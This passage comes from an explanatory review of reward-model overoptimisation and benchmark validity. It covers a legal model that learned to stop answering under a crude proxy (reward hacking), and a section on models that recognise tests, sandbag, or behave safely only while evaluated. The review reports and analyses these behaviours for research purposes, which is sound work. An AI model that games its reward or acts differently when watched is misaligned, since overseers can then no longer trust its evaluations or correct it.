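Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a share p of all answers suitable. The developer has L comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They prove that the average gold reward cannot rise by more than

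σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pL)))

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, raising the mean of a normal variable by g standard deviations takes at least g²/2 nats, so K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Second, L comparisons involve at most 2L different answers, of which about 2pL suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the best use of the data is to pick the best of those 2pL. The highest of J independent normal values averages at most σ√(2 log J) above the mean, and the extra 1 in the formula covers the option of gaining nothing.

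Suppose σ = 1, p = 1% and L = 300,000. Then log(1 + 2pL) is 8.7 nats, and the gain cannot exceed 4.2. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful KL budget by only 2.3 nats, to 11.0, and the maximum gain by 12%, to 4.7. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can come close to this limit. That proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it further never lowers the gold reward on average. The theorem therefore explains why the gain must level off. The fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured must come from errors that an ideal proxy would not make.

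The assumption of independent rewards is strong, because it implies that learning about one answer reveals nothing about a similar one, whereas people train reward models to generalise. Nobody can observe p, either. The formula is therefore a guide to how a KL budget should grow with the data, but it does not give a safe number of nats for a particular reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log L) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √L and 57.1% for L. Plain log L explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log L) when the labels were noisy. These results are strong evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that the formula needs the square root.

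These fits describe the height of the peak but do not test where it occurs, which a developer would need to know to set a KL budget. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their data cannot separate the benefit of more labels from the benefit of more varied prompts. The target was again a gold model, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

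### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, using yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. Their proxy was a hand-written formula that rewards citations, legal jargon and length, so the study concerns optimisation against a fixed score, not the failings of a trained reward model. The true reward, which was based on an answer key and did not influence training, was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the response contained no readable answer.

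Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Sahoo and Shenk then compared the model before and after training on 320 other questions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

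The model had mostly stopped giving answers. It was told to put the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments). The proxy rewarded length beyond that limit, so responses grew to the limit and many were probably cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which a test with a higher limit would show. Accuracy on the 35 or so questions it still answered is too uncertain to show whether its legal reasoning changed.

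The flat true reward concealed most of this collapse. Before training, 50% of responses were correct and 40% were wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were correct and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of 0.03. A response with no answer scores 0, almost the same as guessing does on average, so the true reward fell only slightly even though the model had mostly stopped giving answers.

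Sahoo and Shenk propose two measures of divergence during training. The first is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a moving window of 128 entries in the training log. They regard a value near 1 as healthy and a value near 0 as a sign of trouble. The correlation stayed around 0 throughout training and ended at −0.02. But the model was close to guessing from the start, so its true reward was mostly noise, and the proxy, a measure of style, could hardly have correlated with it even before training. A correlation also ignores levels, so if training added 2 to every proxy reward in a window and left the true rewards alone, the correlation would not change.

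The second measure, the regret gap, does compare levels:

regret gap = [M(t) − M(0)] − α × [Y(t) − Y(0)]

M(t) and Y(t) are the smoothed proxy and true rewards at time t. The factor α, which converts true reward into units of proxy reward, is the covariance of M and Y divided by the variance of Y, both calculated over the first 10% of training. If α is 2 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 while the true reward has risen by 0.2, the gap is 1.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1.

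The gap drifted upwards and ended at about 1.1. Its exact size is hard to interpret because the calculation assumes that the proxy and the target move together during the first 10% of training, and they did not. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose. Both measures also require the true reward of every response, so developers can use them only where answers are easy to check.

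These results come from one model, one random seed and one set of proxy weights. They show how completely a policy can exploit a crude proxy, but the scores of a reward model trained on human comparisons would reflect at least some information about whether a response contained an answer.

### Does test accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Before using a reward model, developers usually test it on a fixed set of comparisons. One such set, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

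Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it picks answers on other benchmarks. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the score and the quality of the picks was 0.87.

They then trained policies with 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that scored about the same, near 60. This held only when the reward model matched the policy. High-scoring reward models built on a different descendant of the policy's base model often failed to improve the policy. Training the reward model on different prompts from the policy also hurt performance.

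Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run. Their comparison therefore shows how good a policy can get if training stops at the right moment, but not what happens if training continues for too long.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, followed two runs past that point. They compared two generative reward models, which write an explanation before giving a verdict:

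| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 with an unsound explanation | 20.1% | 36.7% |

Lai and colleagues used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train copies of the same policy, and the reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate evaluations, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. They attribute the collapse to what they call spurious correctness, in which a reward model picks the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason, so a policy trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points.

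The explanation is plausible, but two reward models are too few to establish it. Qwen3-14B is also from the same family as the policy, Qwen3-8B, so the matching effect Malik and colleagues found could account for some of the difference. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which explanations were sound by comparing them with reference explanations it had written itself.

Other studies find that test accuracy is a weak guide to how reward models perform under optimisation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores were related to reward-model quality overall, but that a higher score did not necessarily produce a better policy on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, the best benchmark's ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their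 results in best-of-n selection and 0.37 with their results in PPO. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six models were ranked, and with six models even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance.

The correlation of 0.87 partly reflects the wide range in quality of the 113 reward models, since it is easy to tell a very bad one from a good one. But the difference between best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning also makes sense, because a test set measures average accuracy on ordinary answers, and best-of-16 selection stays close to those. The stock phrase occurs once in 10,000 answers, so a test with 2,000 prompts and four answers to each would contain it about once. Two reward models could therefore have the same accuracy although only one of them overrates the phrase, and reinforcement learning could make that the most important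 difference between them.

Accuracy may also be a better predictor within a family of similar reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to best-of-n selection, regardless of their size and training data. The proxies all shared an architecture and a source of labels. A fixed test is therefore a reasonable way to reject bad reward models or compare versions of one training recipe, but a poor way to choose among good reward models from different developers.

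### Improving the reward model

The most direct remedy is a better reward model. With larger proxy models, Gao and colleagues could optimise further before the gold reward fell. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning without a gold model. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the larger model also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics test, although coding results differed by less than 1%.

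Lai and colleagues instead changed how they trained the reward model. Ordinary training, which rewards any correct verdict, raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 87.9% to 88.1%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound explanations rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. When they rewarded a correct verdict only if its explanation was also sound, accuracy reached 92.0% and the unsound share fell to 14.6%. They report that policies trained with these reward models improved consistently. However, Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reference explanations for both training and testing, so some of the gain in soundness may reflect closer agreement with Gemini. The improvement in policies is stronger evidence for the method than the improvement in explanations, because a written explanation may not be what determined the verdict.

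### KL penalties

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty could prevent a decline but not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formulas show what it costs to stop in the wrong place. If the policy's distance d is c times the distance at the peak, it keeps a share c(1 − log c) of the peak gain under reinforcement learning and c(2 − c) under best-of-n selection:

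| Distance d, relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 85% | 75% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 61% | 0% |

These shares do not depend on a or b. A developer unsure where the peak is should therefore err on the side of stopping early.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small change in quality. Sahoo and Shenk used a KL penalty with β = 0.02, and their model still stopped answering. When accuracy on the 84 questions had fallen to 33%, the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour, and that KL divergence is a poor way to compare training methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain, but reached a higher peak. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong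 for another. Malik and colleagues tried two values of β, and neither corrected for a mismatched reward model.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their average or lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose the target and each model's error both have a variance of 1. With one model, half of a high score reflects the target on average, by the formula for the regressional effect. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2, which raises that share to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the variance falls only to 0.6 and the share is 63%. Adding more such models cannot raise it above 67%.

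Taking the lowest score has the same weakness, because it doesn't help when every model scores an answer too highly. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such errors. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

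### Retraining on fresh outputs

Developers can also pause, collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers, and train a new reward model on them. This brings the calibration population P closer to the population of use Q. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each new reward model has the same a and b, the total gain is

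k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. In the earlier example, with a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to 4.28.

Gao and colleagues derived this figure rather than measuring it, and it is probably too optimistic. Under the formula, the gain increases without limit as k grows, which cannot be right, and they accept that the formula must fail once the rounds become short enough. The assumption that a stays the same is also doubtful, since their larger and better policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one. The theorem of Aouad and colleagues does not resolve this, because it assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance.

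The timing of retraining also matters, because a reward model learns only from differences between two answers. Once every new answer contains the overrated phrase, comparing two of them provides no information about it. A developer would have to retrain before then or compare new answers with old ones. Fresh comparisons also cannot correct a mistake that the labellers share with the reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other over many rounds often end up with the same blind spots.

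## Benchmark scores under changed test conditions

A benchmark score can mislead even if nobody has optimised for it, because a model that does well on one set of questions may do worse on another. One way to measure this is to build a second set of questions in the same way as the first and compare the model's scores on the two.

### Repeating ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller set of labelled pictures. They took images from the same sources as the original developers, gave annotators the same instructions, and tested existing models on the new versions. Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

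The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 80% on the original test would score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 60% would score about 46%. The original scores therefore overstated accuracy on the new test by more than 10 points, but the better of two models on the original test was usually also better on the new one.

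The drop is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 new images is only about one point. The newest models dropped the least, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause. Researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade, and if this had caused the drop through a Goodhart effect, the newest models should have dropped the most, since they came after the most tuning.

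Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. If so, the drop was mainly a covariate shift, in which the mix of easy and hard images changed. Their comparison would not detect overfitting that was equal in every model, but the earliest models seem unlikely to have overfit as much as the latest.

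### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on data like its training data ("in-distribution") and on data that differed from it ("out-of-distribution"). When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a line. The line explained 99.6% of the variance across 219 models on the ImageNet replication, and 98.4% across 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

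The lines are straight on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The conversion changes how some of the earlier CIFAR-10 results look:

| CIFAR-10 model | Original test | New test | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
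| VGG, an older neural network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Random features, a method that predates both | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The best and oldest models dropped by the same amount on the probit scale, although the best model seems far more robust in percentage points. It lost fewer points mainly because it had fewer borderline images to lose. This also slightly weakens the argument against overfitting. On ImageNet, the best model dropped by 0.36 on the probit scale and AlexNet, a much older model, by 0.31. The difference is close to sampling error, so newer models did not hold up better, but there is still no clear sign that they had overfitted more.

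Theory does not guarantee a linear relationship between a model's accuracy on two distributions. The standard results limit how far the two accuracies can differ, but if that limit is 15 points, two models that start 10 points apart can swap places. The linear relationship broke down in some of Miller and colleagues' tests. One dataset, Camelyon17, contains images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so accuracy on the familiar hospitals was almost useless for choosing a model for the new one.

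On a dataset of wildlife photographs, plotting models' scores on the original test against their scores on new data gave two lines instead of one. Models first trained on ImageNet followed one line, and models trained only on the wildlife photographs followed the other. A line fitted to one family of models may therefore not hold for another, and two models with equal scores can perform differently on new data because of how they were trained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something similar when they gave older and newer language models the same preparation for a test.

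Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. A model can fit a wrong label by relying on an irrelevant detail, such as the background of a photograph. This may lower its accuracy only slightly on familiar images but much more where the backgrounds change. They prove when this can produce a large error for a simple linear classifier, and they also demonstrate the effect on real datasets.

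A close linear fit between original and new scores can also hide failures in part of the data. Suppose model A scores 80% on the original test and model B scores 90%. On 90% of the new cases, A scores 70% and B scores 80%, but on the other 10%, A scores 60% and B scores 40%. Overall, A scores 69% and B scores 76%, so the ranking holds even though B scores 20 points lower than A on a tenth of the new cases.

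Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets. According to MIT EECS's article on the study, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for new cases that the models with the best original scores tended to get wrong. A search like this will always find some cases by luck, but the subsets they found were semantically coherent, meaning that the cases had something recognisable in common, which is less likely to happen by chance. A hospital whose patients all resemble such a subset could not rely on the overall line.

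### The mix of easy and hard items

A ranking can reverse when a new test contains more hard questions, even if each model is as good at each kind of question as before. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a set of weights on levels of difficulty. Each question counts equally, so a benchmark with 80% easy questions gives easy work 80% of the weight, whether or not users' work has that mix.

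Take two invented models and only two levels of difficulty:

| | Easy items | Hard items | Benchmark (80% easy) | Users' work (40% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 84.0% | 62.0% |
| Model B | 88% | 60% | 82.4% | 71.2% |
| A's lead | 7 | −20 | 1.6 | −9.2 |

A leads on the benchmark, but B is clearly better for the users. If a share h of the items are hard, A's lead is 7(1 − h) − 20h = 7 − 27h, so the ranking reverses when hard items exceed about 26% of the total. If an analyst published each model's accuracy on hard items and on the rest, users could work out the ranking for their own mix.

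Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much a change of mix can distort a comparison. They place items on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1 and measure the distance W between two mixes, which is the average distance items would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. (This is the Wasserstein distance.) If the gap between two models changes by at most L for each unit of difficulty, then

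change in the gap ≤ L × W

If easy items in the example are placed at 0.2 and hard ones at 0.8, changing the benchmark's mix to the users' mix moves 40% of the items by 0.6, so W = 0.24. The gap changes by 27 points over a distance of 0.6, so L = 45. L × W is therefore 10.8 points, exactly how far the gap moved, from 1.6 in A's favour to 9.2 in B's. The theorem rules out a reversal only if the true gap is larger than L × W, and here it is smaller.

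They then estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks. By default, they compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty, which they defend as the neutral choice when nobody knows which mix of difficulties matters. Ten benchmarks were at a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was furthest away at 0.18.

This doesn't show that ten leaderboards are in the wrong order. To estimate difficulty, Sun and colleagues used a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on a model's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

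P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

Under this formula, the model with the higher θ has the better chance on every item, so changing the mix of items could not reverse a ranking. A reversal needs models like A and B, which are good at different difficulty levels and do not fit the formula. The theorem shows what could happen to such models but doesn't establish how common they are. The scale also runs from the easiest to the hardest item within each benchmark, so a benchmark could have a perfectly even spread and still contain nothing as hard as the work its users do.

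A benchmark may have no items at some levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within such a gap, the score may not change, however many times the developer repeats the test. In the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the widest gap covered 18% of the difficulty scale. Thirty items scattered at random would leave a widest gap of about 13% on average, so most of the gap comes from the small number of problems. The number of problems explains much less of the gap in HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. Its widest gap is 16.5%, while random scatter would leave between 3% and 4%. A developer who used HumanEval to track training could miss real progress.

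To fill the gaps, the researchers had a language model rewrite existing questions to a chosen difficulty, and human experts checked the results. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the three widest gaps by about a third on average.

### Rewording the questions

Rewording a question is a smaller shift still, since the answer stays the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a test of 34 language models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Most models lost accuracy and very few improved, but their ranking stayed largely the same, as it did on the repeated ImageNet.

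Contamination could explain some of the fall. A model that saw the original questions in training may remember the answers but fail to recognise a paraphrase. Older benchmarks have had more time to leak into training data, so more models should do worse on their paraphrases. This tended to be the case, but the correlation with release date (−0.33) was not significant. Paraphrases can also be clumsier than the originals, which would lower scores even for models that had seen neither.

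*The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks, with problems phrased in multiple ways. On average, the share of problems a model solved under every phrasing was 74.7 percentage points lower than the share it solved under at least one. The language model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with the original wording, but solved fewer than 40% of the problems under every phrasing.

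A gap of this kind can be large even when the usual score is accurate. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem under any phrasing, independently each time. With 20 phrasings, it solves about 12% of the problems every time (0.9²⁰) and nearly 100% at least once. The gap is 88 points, yet the model's accuracy is 90% whichever phrasing the benchmark uses. More phrasings would widen the gap.

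The researchers also found that strong models lost more correct answers than they gained when problems were reworded. This is partly because a model that solves 93 of 100 problems can lose 93 correct answers but gain only 7.

To estimate how many of a company's requests a model will handle, an evaluator needs the model's average accuracy over the wordings employees actually use. Worst-case accuracy is the better measure when the answer must stay the same however a question is phrased, as when a nurse asks about a dose, and Phi-4's 93.4% is a poor guide to it.

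### Red-team prompts and real queries

Safety benchmarks often differ from ordinary use by design. Testers write red-team prompts to provoke a harmful answer, and most users never send anything like them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measured how much two widely used prompt sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

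The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. On a measure based on distinctive words, their average similarity was 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of each sentence gave 0.19 and 0.055. Part of this difference arises because the benchmarks cover only a few topics, and prompts on a few topics resemble one another more than they resemble varied queries.

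Kaur cautions that AdvBench could be far from the ordinary queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M and still be close to what attackers send, which is what a safety benchmark is supposed to resemble. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.57%, but only for prompts drawn from the same source. A model could be safe in every language except one that the benchmark leaves out, and always comply with harmful requests in that language. It would pass the benchmark however many prompts were added from the same source. If 5% of real attacks used the omitted language, at least 5% of all attacks would succeed.

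Even for prompts from the same source, a sample of 520 may give a less precise estimate than its size suggests, because testers often write many variants of one template. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times that for independent prompts. The 520 prompts then give about the same precision as 274 independent ones.

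The measured rate of harmful output can also depend on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early language model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If they counted a prompt when any of its responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

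### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also differ from real use because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Kaur cites evidence that language models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, which testers call sandbagging. A model could similarly refuse harmful requests only while it is being evaluated. The ability to do this does not show how often models do it, but even occasional recognition could make a good safety result unreliable.

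In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 1% of risky requests in ordinary use. If it behaved the same way in a test of 520 prompts, it would have a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers. If it instead recognised 95% of the prompts as test prompts and refused those, its rate of harmful answers in the test would fall to 0.05%, and its chance of giving none would rise to 77%. Testers who used ten times as many prompts would probably see a few harmful answers, but they would estimate a rate of about 0.05%, a twentieth of the rate in ordinary use.

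The problem is worse if the model decides once for the whole test whether it is being evaluated, instead of judging each prompt separately. If it concludes that it is, it may behave well throughout, and clean answers after the first then add no evidence. Kaur uses information theory to make the general point that if every answer depends on a single policy the model adopts, all the answers together cannot provide more information than that policy does.

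If testers could record whether the model had recognised each prompt as a test, they could look only at the prompts it had taken for real use. Without that record, the difference between testing and use looks like a concept shift.

Kaur recommends a positive control, in which testers first run their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Suppose the procedure flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable model (90%) as from a dangerous one (10%), so a single clean run is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If the procedure instead flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, it catches dangerous models just as often, but a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model (15%) as from a dangerous one (10%).

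The control works only if the new model is no better than the reference model at recognising tests. If a dangerous new model recognised the procedure half the time and then behaved well, the procedure would expose it 45% of the time instead of 90%. A clean result would then be only 1.6 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one, although the testers would still believe it was nine times as likely.

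### Published and private tests

Good benchmark scores bring customers and investment, so developers have a reason to concentrate on whatever a benchmark measures. This leads to contamination and to training on the test task, and the second can happen even if no test questions leak. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask whether an evaluator could prevent this by keeping the tests secret. They model evaluation as a game in which the evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer decides what kind of model to build, and the evaluator then publishes a score.

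A hypothetical example shows how keeping test tasks secret can help. A developer divides one unit of effort between two skills, and performance on each skill is the square root of the effort spent on it. Society values both skills equally, but the evaluator has tasks for only the first. If the evaluator publishes those tasks, the developer puts all its effort into the first skill. Performance is then 1 on the first skill and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.5.

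Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks secret, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the test will be about the second skill. The developer chooses the effort e on the first skill to maximise

0.8 × √e + 0.2 × √(1 − e)

The best choice is e = 16/17. Performance is then 0.97 on the first skill and 0.24 on the second, so the average rises to 0.61. If the developer thought both skills equally likely, it would split its effort evenly and the average would be 0.71, the highest possible. The developer doesn't know that the evaluator can't test one of the skills, so the evaluation improves that skill too.

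Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed, published set of tasks that omits something relevant, there are social priorities under which the set can lead to a worse model than society could have had. They also prove that testing on one randomly chosen secret task works well if the developer's beliefs about the test are close to what society values. But secrecy achieves nothing if the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator cares about only one skill.

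Each published result gives the developer a better idea of what the evaluator tests. With k tasks in each round, the loss to society after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that exist and B is the largest difference any task can show between two models. Testing on fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier, because their variance is roughly proportional to 1/k. Since the loss can never exceed B in any case, the formula stops being informative once the evaluator has revealed N/3 tasks. With 400 tasks in existence and 4 in each round, that happens after about 33 rounds. The formula is also an upper limit, so real losses could grow much more slowly.

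The developer is learning which kinds of task to expect, so new questions of the same kind would not stop the leak. The evaluator has to add kinds of task it previously neglected, for instance after users report failures that no benchmark predicted. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the loss kept growing unless the evaluator corrected its choice of tasks, in which case the loss peaked and then declined.

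These results and the simulations both assume an idealised developer, so they don't measure how real companies respond to secret tests. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that secret benchmarks are harder for outsiders to audit and that adding tasks is slow, as with HELM, a large public evaluation project that added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. In their model, an evaluator does worst when it publishes everything and rarely updates it, which they note is how many benchmarks work.

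### Scores and outcomes

Even a private test with the right mix of questions can fail to measure whether a model achieves what people want from it in the world. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects more than two dozen cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems with good scores had disappointing results. A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's validation. In use, it missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. In another case, nearly 40% of the programs a coding assistant wrote contained security vulnerabilities.

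The two failures require different checks. Hospitals could have discovered the sepsis model's problem by repeating the validation on their own patients. The coding benchmarks measured only whether programs passed functional tests, so the evaluators would have needed to add security tests.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring the change in what people can do, which they call utility:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

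How much an AI assistant changes a person's performance depends on when it is measured and whether the person still has the assistant. Suppose a programmer can complete 60% of a set of tasks alone and 80% with an assistant. After six months of relying on the assistant, the programmer can still complete 80% with it but only 55% alone. The assistant's contribution has grown from 20 points to 25 because the programmer's own ability has fallen by 5. A benchmark that tests the assistant by itself measures none of these quantities.

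They conclude from their cases that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. The cases can't support that conclusion because they are a collection of failures rather than a sample of deployments. Several also concern older prediction systems, not generative AI. To estimate how often good scores lead to bad outcomes, researchers would have to choose deployments without knowing how they turned out.

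The cases also do not show that scores are useless for choosing between systems. Testing that would require comparing several models with different scores in the same hospital, or several coding assistants in the same company.

### Agreement across benchmarks

Benchmarks are inexpensive, anyone can repeat them, and they give every model the same test. Model rankings largely held when researchers repeated ImageNet and paraphrased language benchmarks, although accuracies fell. Kaur also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. How much evidence a benchmark provides about a failure depends on how often that failure occurs. A test of 520 independent prompts will almost always catch a harm rate of 1%, but 95% of the time it will miss a rate of one in 10,000.

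Agreement among many benchmarks can only rule out errors that differ from test to test. If a model leads on twenty different tests, a quirk in one of them cannot be the reason, but a flaw shared by all twenty could be.

Suppose each benchmark score is G + e, where G is something all the benchmarks measure and e is an error specific to that benchmark. Suppose also that G has a variance of 2 across models, each e has a variance of 1, and G and the errors are all independent. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 2/3. Averaging twenty benchmarks reduces the error variance to 0.05, so the average has a correlation of 0.99 with G.

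If G is the ability that users need, the average is an excellent proxy. But G could instead be the sum of that ability and test-taking skill, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between any two benchmarks would still be 2/3, and the average would still track G almost perfectly, but its correlation with the ability would be only 0.70. The scores would look the same in both cases, even with another hundred benchmarks of the same kind. Giving every model the same preparation, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, could remove some of the difference in test-taking skill. Finding out how much remained would require measuring what the models achieve for users.

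## Criteria for a valid surrogate

Developers often use a benchmark score or a reward to decide whether a change improved a model. That is a claim about the change's effect, and a correlation between the proxy M and the target Y is not enough to support it, because M may cause Y, Y may cause M, or something else may cause both. Raising M raises Y only in the first case, and even then the change that raised M may have had other effects.

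Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have studied what makes a surrogate valid, because drug trials often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to see which patients fall ill or die.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats from the ventricles are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats save lives.

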